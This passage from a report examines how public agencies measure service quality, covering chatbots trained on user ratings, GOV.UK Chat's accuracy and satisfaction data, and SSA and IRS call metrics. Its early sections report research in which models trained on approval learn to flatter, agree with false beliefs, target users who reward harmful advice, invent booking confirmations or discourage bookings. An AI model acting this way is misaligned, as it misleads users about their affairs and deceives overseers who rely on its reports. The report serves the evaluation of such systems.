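Outcomes are a better measure than users' approval, but they are hard to train on because they appear weeks later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a credit-assignment problem for chatbots that give personal advice. The longer an outcome takes to appear, the harder it is to tell which reply contributed to it, so developers train on immediate signals. A benefits agency is better placed than most chatbot makers because it has a record of whether a claim arrived, though it cannot easily find out whether someone's life has improved.

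### Two percent of users

Even a small share of users who reward bad answers can affect what a model learns. Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting by making only 2 percent of the simulated users reward the model for approving of harmful behaviour. The model also received a short note on each user's character. After training, it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and gave nearly everyone else appropriate answers.

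Such a pattern is hard to find with ordinary checks. If an agency reviewed 50 randomly chosen conversations, it would on average see one from the affected group, and in more than a third of reviews it would see none. Overall satisfaction would look fine, partly because the people who received the harmful answers liked them.

The model learned to treat users differently even when the note did not describe anyone as gullible. In a further experiment, half of the users rewarded harmful approval, and the only other difference was that they liked red while the rest liked blue. The model still learned to tell the two groups apart. In another experiment, nothing distinguished the groups at the start, so the model had to rely on what users said during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with the users who rewarded this and in 20 percent of the rest. Agencies often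 know a person's age, health and payment history. If an agency gave a model access to these records and trained it on ratings, the model could in principle learn to treat people differently based on any of these details.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A buyer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

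The other remedy was a filter, a separate model that read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the assistant could be trained on them as good examples. This often helped, though none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from inventing confirmations, but the assistant began to talk people out of booking. It told someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter was given the hidden error and instructions to treat concealing it as deception, but it often failed to remove conversations with this friendly discouragement.

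The equivalent in a benefits office would be an agent that responds to a failed submission by suggesting that the claim may not be worth the trouble. The log would contain no false statements, the person might leave satisfied, and the agency would save money. Only a fall in take-up would show that something had gone wrong.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

An agency that wants better ratings could also make its chatbot friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer, adding empathy and validation while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no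 user ratings.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four tests, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

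The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better, so training itself was not the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a buyer might not notice the difference. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

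The study used quiz questions, and nobody has shown that the same figures apply to advice on benefits. But the conditions that produced the worst results are common in a benefits office. People who have just lost a job or a partner may well write in distress, and may misunderstand the rules. If a claimant wrongly believes that a redundancy payment doesn't count as income, a chatbot that agrees in order to comfort them could leave them with a debt later. A chatbot can be polite and still correct the user, but agencies need to test accuracy again after changing its tone.

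### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involves ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

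OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

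Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases over such concerns even when A/B tests looked good.

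This is weaker evidence about training than the experiments, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed. It is stronger evidence about management, because a company with far more testing capacity than most public agencies gave good ratings more weight than a warning from its own experts.

### Is preference training really to blame?

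*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, as many researchers have assumed. In preference training, developers adjust a model towards the replies that people or other models prefer. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict large amounts of text and then to imitate example answers. The researchers used three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose makers have released a copy from each stage of training. They gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. The table shows the average scores of the three models, in percent.

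| Test | After learning from text | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. In each of the nine combinations of model and test, the model trained only on example answers already scored at least 92 percent as high for sycophancy as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

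This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in models like these, so an agency can't assume its chatbot is free of sycophancy just because nobody trained it on ratings. But the study doesn't undermine the result of the booking experiment. The three models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected replies, whereas Williams and colleagues collected new ratings from their users in every round, which let the model build on replies that had earned good ratings. Also, none of the three tests would detect a model falsely reporting that a claim had gone through.

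Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models wrote many of the example answers, and that those models had already been through preference training. Users' or raters' preferences may therefore have entered at an earlier stage, in a way the study could not trace. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examines the preferences themselves and reaches a partly similar conclusion. It counts agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction. In three large collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by modest margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right.

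The details are less reassuring for anyone who plans to use public ratings. Chatbot Arena, which had the 8.6-point margin, collects votes from ordinary users on an open website. When those users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points. Citizens who rate a government chatbot are probably more like Chatbot Arena's users, although a question about a tax deadline is very different from a moral dispute.

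Yang and colleagues followed models through training, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined the human judgements without training a model on them. Both teams found that human preferences explain less than many people assumed. Yang and colleagues point to the example answers as another cause, and the Meta team tested two others.

Researchers trained models using AI judges to score their replies. They told some judges to reward a quality such as supportiveness or empathy, and others to reward its opposite. Models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for the second. The researchers had chosen these 20 qualities because they were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen qualities gave mixed results. Still, an agency that has an AI judge grade its chatbot for empathy might reward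 agreement without meaning to.

The larger effect occurred without any training. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic and described people's personalities and lives, so they differ from a benefits file. Even so, governments that want agents to know each citizen's circumstances should test whether that knowledge makes the answers more accurate or only more agreeable.

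### Do governments train models on citizens' ratings?

The experiments show what could happen if a government trained a model on citizens' approval, but not whether any government does. A documented case would require a contract, technical report or official statement that describes citizens' ratings as training data, and none of the official documents on the services discussed so far does so. The claim that governments train AI systems on citizens' approval is therefore an inference from what is technically possible and from what companies do.

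The question is most pressing for AI for All, Korea's programme of free AI agents, because SK Telecom already plans to improve its agent by watching how customers react. If the company trained its model on those reactions, it would be training on citizens' approval with public support, whether or not a ministry had asked it to.

Users' ratings can also shape a public service indirectly, even if the agency running it never trains a model on them. A company collects thumbs up and down from people who use its consumer chatbot for homework, recipes or personal advice, and uses them to train its next model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company trains its models on such ratings. An agency then buys access to the company's model, as the team behind GOV.UK Chat did with a commercial one, and adds its own instructions and documents.

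It is unknown how much of this influence remains in a government chatbot. A model given official documents may have the right facts about a benefit and still agree with a user who has misread them. AI companies also work to reduce sycophancy, as OpenAI did after April 2025, but the results vary widely between models. In the Meta team's test, adding a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini and by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, so an agency's choice of model could matter more than anything it does afterwards.

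Public benchmarks are a poor basis for that choice, because Williams and colleagues found that these benchmarks often missed the harmful behaviour. Before signing a contract, an agency could run its own test by connecting the model to a copy of its claims system, making a few hundred submissions fail on purpose, and counting how often the model reports the failure to the claimant.

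## What satisfaction ratings reveal about a benefits or tax service

The British team behind GOV.UK Chat does not train it on citizens' ratings. The team trains no models at all, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record that the science and technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025. The team uses an unmodified Claude model from Anthropic, and keeps its own set of questions and ideal answers only for testing. Users' opinions can still influence the chatbot through the people who run it. They have surveyed users since 2023 and have also checked the accuracy of the answers, so it is possible to compare what users thought of the service with how accurate it was.

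When someone asks a question, the software searches official guidance for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer with links to the pages it used. The software does not decide claims or have access to anyone's records.

### What users can judge

People who have just dealt with a tax or benefits office know better than anyone whether the staff were polite, whether the explanation was clear, how long it took and how much trouble it was, but they are badly placed to judge whether the answer was right. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for things that customers cannot easily assess even after a purchase. A car owner can tell that the car now runs, but not whether it needed all the work the garage did. Tax information is similar, because someone who needs to ask about capital gains tax probably can't spot a wrong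 answer.

In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) describes asking GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot replied that no tax would arise, but the rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value. If the giver had bought a second home for £200,000 and it was now worth £300,000, they could owe tax on the £100,000 gain even though no money had changed hands. A user might well have rated the chatbot's answer highly, because it gave them good news in plain English within seconds and the tax bill would not arrive until much later.

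A missed entitlement is even harder to notice because no bill comes. People have asked GOV.UK Chat whether there is financial help for someone who is unable to work. Suppose a person qualifies for two benefits, and a chatbot describes one worth £80 a week but leaves out the other, worth £60 a week. The person claims the first and is grateful for the help, but loses £3,120 a year.

### Three pilots of GOV.UK Chat

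In 2023 the Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try a prototype that used an OpenAI model, and it received 157 survey replies, according to its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Nearly 70 percent of users found the responses useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied. But experts who assessed a sample of the answers found that they fell short of the accuracy required for GOV.UK and that a few presented incorrect information as fact.

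A much larger pilot began in November 2024. It ran on 30 GOV.UK pages for businesses (Markson, 2024, *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial*), so its results are weak evidence about benefit claimants. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 10,136 users and 23,838 questions. The team analysed 576 surveys, set timed tasks for 99 people, asked 15 others to keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand.

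In October 2025 the team put the chatbot into a test version of the GOV.UK app for iPhones, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of these questions. Only 45 people responded to the survey, of whom 33 (73 percent) considered the chatbot useful and 29 (64 percent) were satisfied.

Accuracy rose from 76 percent at the earliest benchmark to 90 percent over the project, but satisfaction in 2025 was about the same as it had been with the prototype. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that fail cover only part of the question.

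The team knew that errors had fallen by more than half because it had checked the answers, and it could not have learned this from its satisfaction scores. The comparison does not show that people are indifferent to accuracy. With 45 replies, the margin of error on the 64 percent is about 14 points either way, even if the people who replied were a random sample, so a real improvement of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. The two pilots also had different participants and took place two years apart.

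The scores also lack a baseline. A reader of the 2024 post asked whether satisfaction with GOV.UK's ordinary search was higher or lower than 65 percent. The lead data scientist replied that the team had made no direct comparison because its measures for search were not suitable. According to DSIT, later research found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the website, and comparable to using the search box. That comparison is more useful for deciding whether to expand the service than the fact that 64 percent of users were satisfied.

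### Faster answers or more accurate ones

GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The team simulated four response speeds in a study with 144 participants, and satisfaction rose when answers came faster. The newest AI models were more powerful but slower, so the team could probably have improved its ratings by choosing a faster, less accurate model.

The GOV.UK Chat team put accuracy first. Its lead product manager told a reader that the team had chosen the model for its accuracy, provided the delay was acceptable. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the six criteria by which the team judged changes: whether answers stick to official content, whether they address the question, accuracy, completeness, reliability, and the risk of inappropriate output. Each change had to improve at least one of these without harming the others. Neither satisfaction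 nor speed is on the list. In a parliamentary answer from March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister likewise named accuracy, clarity and safety as the priorities.

A rough calculation supports the team's choice. Suppose a wrong answer takes someone half an hour (1,800 seconds) to sort out. A version that replied five seconds sooner would then save people time overall only if it caused fewer than one extra mistake in every 360 answers, a fall in accuracy of about 0.3 percentage points. That is before counting any lost benefit or tax penalty. Speed affects ratings more than this calculation would justify, because every user notices the wait and few discover a mistake. But speed has some value beyond the seconds saved, since people who give up waiting get no answer.

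The team still wants to raise its satisfaction score, and mentions faster answers as a way to do it. One option is streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model writes the rest. Users liked streaming in tests, but the team would have to redesign its safeguards to allow it, because a second check currently examines the complete answer before anyone sees it.

### The chatbot since its wider release

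All users of the GOV.UK app gained access to the chatbot on 26 March 2026, without any publicity. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. It states that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the pilot but gives no new figures for accuracy or satisfaction. In the pilots, the chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If it answered the same share of these 15,000 questions and 10 percent of those answers fell short, about 1,300 answers would have been wrong or incomplete.

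LITRG's test in May was a small outside check that covered only tax. The chatbot answered some questions well. It correctly explained, for example, that £5,000 of bank interest was below the level at which savings income alone requires a tax return, and mentioned other reasons someone might need to file one. Overall, LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90 percent.

One of the weaker answers was about winter fuel payments, which help pensioners with heating costs. The tester mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the payment had to be repaid. The chatbot began with a confident no. But repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 of taxable income would have to repay it. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG feared that some people would read only the first line.

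To make answers faster, Government Digital Service intends to stream them from March 2027, showing the first part of each answer as soon as it is ready. A misleading opening line could then appear alone for several seconds before the qualification. Unless the team also changes how answers begin, users might rate the service more highly but come away less well informed.

### How a refusal affects the score

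GOV.UK Chat only provides information. When an agency decides claims, people's ratings also tend to reflect the decision they got, as British assessors found with penalty payers. Research on other kinds of official decision suggests that this effect is large. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), a series of experiments by Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, whether people got the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted a decision, ahead of fair procedures. Accepting a decision is different from being satisfied with a benefits office, so we cannot infer from these experiments how far apart the ratings of approved and refused claimants would be.

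An invented example shows how a gap in satisfaction between approved and refused claimants would affect a score. Suppose that 1,000 people claim a benefit. The agency approves 600, of whom 85 percent are satisfied, and refuses 400, of whom 35 percent are satisfied. The agency then either introduces a longer form, which deters 200 of the people it would have refused from claiming, or writes clearer refusal letters, which raise satisfaction among refused claimants to 45 percent.

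| | At the start | Longer form | Clearer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who claim | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied, among those approved | 510 of 600 | 510 of 600 | 510 of 600 |
| Satisfied, among those refused | 140 of 400 | 70 of 200 | 180 of 400 |
| Overall satisfaction | 65% | 72.5% | 69% |

A manager with a satisfaction target would do better to choose the longer form than the clearer letters. The longer form raises the score by 7.5 points without improving the service for anyone, while the clearer letters help 40 people but raise the score by only 4 points.

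Whether the 200 people lost anything depends on why they stayed away. If the form had included an accurate eligibility test, it would have spared them a pointless claim. But if the agency would have wrongly refused some of them, those people have lost a decision they could have challenged. The score goes up by the same amount either way. It would also go up, to 70 percent, if the agency approved 100 claims it ought to refuse.

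An agency can avoid much of this confusion by publishing separate scores for approved and refused claimants. In the example, the longer form leaves the scores at 85 percent for approved claimants and 35 percent for refused ones, while the clearer letters raise the score among refused claimants to 45 percent. The agency would also need to report how many people started a claim and how many finished it, because separate scores leave out anyone who gave up.

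### People who never answer the survey

In the app pilot, only 45 of the 641 users (7 percent) responded to the survey. If everyone who did not respond was dissatisfied, the true satisfaction rate was below 5 percent, and if they were all satisfied, it was above 97 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey responses cannot narrow the range. A bigger pilot with the same response rate would reduce the margin of error but would not solve this problem.

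Non-response can bias a satisfaction score in either direction, because both delighted and angry people have a reason to reply. The GOV.UK app as a whole has received both praise and poor ratings. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026), a post for the app's first anniversary, quotes survey respondents who found it simple and well organised. A reader called Dan asked how this fitted with the poor ratings in the app stores. The communications team replied that the ratings reflected a wish for more personalisation and more useful features, and that it hoped they would improve as more people benefited from the app. By then the app had been downloaded more than 600,000 times. The survey respondents and the store reviewers had all chosen to give an opinion, so neither group can represent the people who installed the app and gave none.

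Other people never get the chance to give a rating. The 2025 pilot excluded anyone without an iPhone. The released version also works on Android, but it still requires a smartphone and a government login. When a reader asked about people without smartphones, the team replied that the guidance was still available on the website and that it planned to explore a web version of the chatbot. Starting with an app may be a reasonable way to introduce a new service, but it means the ratings come from people who managed to download it and sign in.

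The most important group missing from a benefit service's satisfaction ratings is usually the people who began a claim and gave up. The agency often has their contact details from the unfinished form. Phoning 100 of them would probably teach it more than another 1,000 surveys at the end of successful claims, though it would need permission to use the details this way.

### The effect of expectations

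Two people can receive the same service and rate it differently because they expected different things. The standard explanation is the expectancy-disconfirmation model. In its simplest form, satisfaction depends on how well the service performed and on the gap between that performance and what the person expected. A service that deserves 7 out of 10 pleasantly surprises someone who expected a 5 and disappoints someone who expected an 8.

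In 1980 the marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out an influential version of the idea that satisfaction depends partly on how a service compares with what people expected, and tested it on reactions to a flu vaccination. Gregg Van Ryzin applied the model to city government in 2004. His survey of New Yorkers found that the gap between expectations and performance helped to explain how satisfied they were with public services. But people who like a service may remember having expected less of it when surveyed, so in 2013 Van Ryzin ran an experiment on street cleaning that varied both participants' expectations and the conditions they saw. The results supported the core of the model.

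The evidence is mixed on whether an agency should promise little so that people are pleasantly surprised. Expectations can also affect what people notice, so that those who expect a good service see a better one. In 2004, Van Ryzin advised city managers to encourage high expectations as well as provide good services. He later found that the results depended on whether researchers measured the gap between expectations and performance by asking people directly if a service had exceeded their expectations or by subtracting one rating from the other.

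According to the model, GOV.UK Chat's scores may have stayed level even as the chatbot improved because people were comparing it with better competitors. In 2023 a chatbot that could answer tax questions in ordinary language was a novelty, but AI tools have since become familiar. The share of British adults who use them rose from 31 to 54 percent in a single year, according to figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited by Government Digital Service. Slower answers may also have lowered the scores, and the surveys are too small to separate the two effects.

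Low expectations of government may raise satisfaction ratings. Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government. Before their first question, one of three introductory screens warns them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. This warning may affect the ratings, but the better reason for it is that some users in the 2023 pilot dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An agency should keep an honest warning even if it lowers satisfaction, since a person who checks the linked page can catch a mistake before it causes harm.

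### What agencies learn by asking

Despite these problems, agencies have good reason to ask people how they were treated. The American reformers of 1993 saw that, without surveys, a monopoly may not notice that the public is unhappy. An agency that stopped surveying people might go back to counting the forms it had processed rather than start measuring whether its decisions were correct.

An agency can measure some of the administrative burden on citizens only by asking them. Its records show when a document arrived, but not that the claimant took a day off work to get it or lay awake worrying about the form. Questions about time, effort and worry would capture this burden better than a general question about satisfaction.

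Research on procedural justice, the fairness of the way officials reach decisions, suggests that satisfaction also depends on how people are treated. In laboratory trials in the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people, whether they won or lost, were more satisfied when each side had its own lawyer than when one neutral investigator handled both cases. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, concluded that fair treatment by the police and courts mattered more to people's view of these authorities than whether they got what they wanted. Esaiasson and colleagues instead emphasise outcomes, but both sides agree that procedures have some effect, which makes the ratings of refused claimants worth collecting. These claimants all received the same unwelcome answer, so if one office's are much happier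 than another's, the likely reasons include better explanations and more respectful staff. The ratings cannot show whether the refusals were right, because courteous staff or a warm chatbot can make a wrong decision easier to accept.

Users' comments can also expose faults that an agency would otherwise miss. Atlanta has a chatbot for its 311 service, through which residents report problems such as potholes and missed rubbish collections. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, analysed 144 comments from its users. One wrote, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" The software recognised only certain keywords and made people confirm their request by choosing from long lists, often several times.

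Another resident had a problem with a sidewalk but had to report it as a street problem before the chatbot would open a case. This would look like a success in the city's figures, because a case was opened and only the resident knew the category was wrong. The chatbot took around 1,000 cases a month, and there was roughly one comment for every hundred cases. That is far too few for a reliable average, but a single comment was enough to reveal this fault. The comments gave little sense of people's deeper reasons, so Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 residents, community leaders and officials.

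New York's WIC programme, which provides food and other support for women, infants and young children, has a virtual assistant called Wanda. Wanda could not take applications, but nearly half of the people who used it believed that they were starting one, according to Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits*. Satisfaction ratings could have hidden this problem, because someone who left with that belief might have given the conversation five stars and then waited for a decision on an application they had never submitted.

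The state and Code for America, a non-profit that works on public technology, first tried live chat with staff. But local agencies run the programme, and the state's chat staff had no access to the agencies' systems, so they often had to send people elsewhere. After the trial, the state decided to improve Wanda and the website instead of investing in live chat. A higher rating for staff friendliness would not have solved the problem, because applicants wanted progress on their applications.

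## Calls, callbacks and chats counted as service

Call counts include people who would never fill in a satisfaction survey, because a telephone system records every caller. But officials still have to decide what counts as waiting, which calls to include in the total and when a conversation was a success. Recent US audits let readers check those decisions at two agencies that together receive nearly 200 million calls a year.

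### How a callback becomes a wait of zero

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits in the United States. Its main telephone measure is average speed of answer, which it describes as the average time callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) explains how callbacks are counted in this average. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes. If someone accepts a later offer, SSA counts only the minutes they spent on hold.

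The audit also gives the average waits of people who stayed in the queue and of people who chose a callback.

| Average, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of answer, as reported | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait in the queue, without a callback | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

The reported 7 minutes for September is lower than the average wait of either group, which is possible only because of the zeros. Over the year to September 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held and 23.8 million by callback, or 28 and 72 percent of the total. Applying these shares to September's waits gives an average for everyone who reached an employee:

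0.28 × 19 + 0.72 × 62 ≈ 50 minutes

This is approximate because September's shares may have been different. Replacing 62 with zero in the same sum gives about 5 minutes, close to the reported 7.

Waiting for a callback is easier than listening to hold music, so 50 minutes overstates the inconvenience. If a minute waiting for a callback is half as bad as a minute on hold, the average is equivalent to 28 minutes on hold. SSA's method treats waiting for a callback as no inconvenience, even though people have to keep their phone at hand and SSA doesn't tell them when to expect the call. If they miss three attempts, they lose their place. If staff haven't reached them by the end of the day, SSA cancels the callback.

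The method also lets the figure improve when nobody gets help any sooner. Suppose 100 callers each wait an hour to speak to someone. If 50 immediately accept a callback, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes. If a more prominent offer persuades 80 to accept, the average falls to 12 minutes.

About 25 million calls that year ended without service because callers hung up, callers missed their callback, SSA cancelled the callback, or the lines were full. The averages exclude the time these callers spent waiting. In September, people who gave up in the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, longer than those who held until someone answered.

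### Accurate figures and a real improvement

The inspector general recalculated SSA's monthly figures from its telephone data, found that the published ones were accurate, and concluded that service had improved. The table supports this conclusion, since all three waits were much shorter in September 2025 than in October 2024. The approximate average for everyone fell from 93 to 50 minutes, or by 46 percent, and the reported speed of answer fell by 45 percent. The official measure therefore seems to have followed the trend well, but its level was far below what most callers experienced, so it is more useful for comparing months than for estimating how long a call will take.

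The Social Security Administration (SSA) responded with a release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, that quotes both findings. Commissioner Frank Bisignano said they came as no surprise and that SSA was serving more people "at significantly faster speeds than ever before". The release also states that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes to 7. Many people would understand the measure that way, but SSA calculates something different.

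Senator Elizabeth Warren, who requested the audit, accused Bisignano of lying about wait times, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The audit shows that the public got an incomplete account, but it doesn't support a charge that the figures were false. SSA published callback waits in the spring of 2025 and removed them in July. Bisignano told lawmakers that SSA did this to avoid discouraging people from calling. That concern is fair, because someone who sees an hour-long wait listed may give up on a benefit. SSA could have addressed it by publishing both waits and explaining that callers don't have to stay on the line.

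At a hearing in June 2026, Bisignano said that waits were now under five minutes and that SSA measured them "the same way every industry does" (*Social Security chief touts customer service metrics*, 2026, from Rep. Larson's office). Even if SSA does measure waits the way companies do, people who need Social Security can't go elsewhere when callbacks take too long, as a company's customers can.

The auditors attributed the improvement to a new telephone platform and to staff transfers. In July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. Employees did no field office work on the days they were assigned to the line. By June 2026, SSA had reassigned more than 2,000 people. The inspector general did not examine how this affected the field offices. SSA's managers said they had found no major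 problems there, and the agency reported that visitors' average wait had fallen by nearly 30 percent in a year.

### Who served the extra callers?

SSA served 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year, 65 percent more than the year before, which implies an increase of about 27 million from about 41 million. Over the same period, automation went from handling about 300,000 calls a month to almost 2.9 million a month, an increase of about 31 million a year. Automation therefore accounts for the whole increase, and employees seem to have served about 4 million fewer callers. These estimates are rough because the auditors did not check the 2024 figures, and SSA could count one automated call several times until it corrected its method in April 2025.

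This is deflection on a very large scale, and some of it must have helped callers. The automated system can answer 74 common questions, report the status of a claim and order a replacement Medicare card at any hour, so people who need only those services have no reason to wait for an employee.

It is much harder to tell how many people got what they needed. SSA invites callers to take a survey after speaking to an employee, and 87 percent of those who answered the relevant question said their issue was resolved at the first contact. It doesn't offer the survey to people who deal only with the automated system. They can leave feedback on a website, but people whose call has just failed may not look for the form. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up in the automated system without completing anything.

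SSA's previous commissioner, Martin O'Malley, said his priority had been first-call resolution. A survey can only estimate how often that happens, but SSA could check whether each person who used the automated system called again within, say, two weeks. A high rate of repeat calls would suggest failure demand, meaning calls people make because an earlier one didn't resolve their problem.

### The calls that the tax agency leaves out

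The IRS has long judged its telephone service by a measure called level of service. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), from the head of an independent office inside the IRS, gives the formula. In simplified form, it is:

Level of service = calls answered ÷ (calls answered + calls lost)

"Calls answered" are those that reach an employee, plus some that end with an information message. "Calls lost" include hang-ups in the queue, busy signals and disconnections. The formula leaves out callers who give up before joining a queue and callers the IRS sends to a voicebot, unless the voicebot transfers them to an employee.

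In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS reported a level of service of 60 percent on its Accounts Management lines, which handle most enquiries about refunds, notices and payments. These lines received about 70 million calls, and employees answered about 19 million, or 26 percent. The IRS arrived at 60 percent by excluding some 27 million calls that went to voicebots and 11 million from people who hung up early, which left about 32 million.

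The lower figure doesn't show how many people got help either. Some people who spoke to a voicebot got their answer, and a person who gets through on the fourth attempt counts as four calls, three of them unanswered.

The reported level of service also depends on which phone lines are counted. For the 2024 tax filing season, the IRS reported a level of service of 88 percent and an average wait of 3 minutes across 33 lines. Across all 60 staffed lines, the level of service was 63 percent and the average wait was 8 minutes, according to *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Even on the 33 lines, the level of service fell to 48 percent in June 2024, after the season ended.

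TIGTA recommended publishing figures for every staffed line year-round. The IRS refused, arguing that the extra wait times would confuse the public and that the level of service measure was not designed to describe taxpayers' experience. It also said it could not drop the measure on its own, because the Treasury and the White House budget office decide which measures go into its budget documents.

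### The price of a high target

Level of service was also a target. In the 2022 filing season, when the IRS was still recovering from the pandemic, the level had fallen to about 15 percent and the average wait was 28 minutes. The Treasury Secretary set a goal of 85 percent for 2023. The IRS hired about 5,000 more people to answer calls, met the goal and cut the average wait to 4 minutes. This was a great improvement for people who called those lines.

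The National Taxpayer Advocate objects that the last gains in the share of calls answered took too much staff time. Calls come in bursts, so an agency that wants to answer 85 percent of them needs enough staff for the busy hours, and many of those staff are idle in the quiet ones. The same employees also handle letters, amended returns and account corrections, but IRS systems do not let them switch to this work between calls. In the 2023 filing season they spent as much as 34 percent of their time waiting for calls, nearly 1.3 million hours in all. *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026) multiplies these hours by 1.21, the average number of account adjustment cases an employee closed per hour, to estimate that the IRS could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time. This is an upper limit because, as the Advocate accepts,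 any telephone service needs some slack.

A hypothetical office shows how answering calls uses staff time. It has 17 employees and receives 100 calls an hour in two busy hours and 40 an hour in the other six, or 440 a day. Each employee can answer four calls an hour and has to spend the whole day either on the phones or on paper cases.

| | 10 on phones, 7 on paper | 17 on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 320 | 376 |
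| Level of service | 73% | 85% |
| Idle hours | 0 | 42 |
| Paper cases closed | 68 | 0 |

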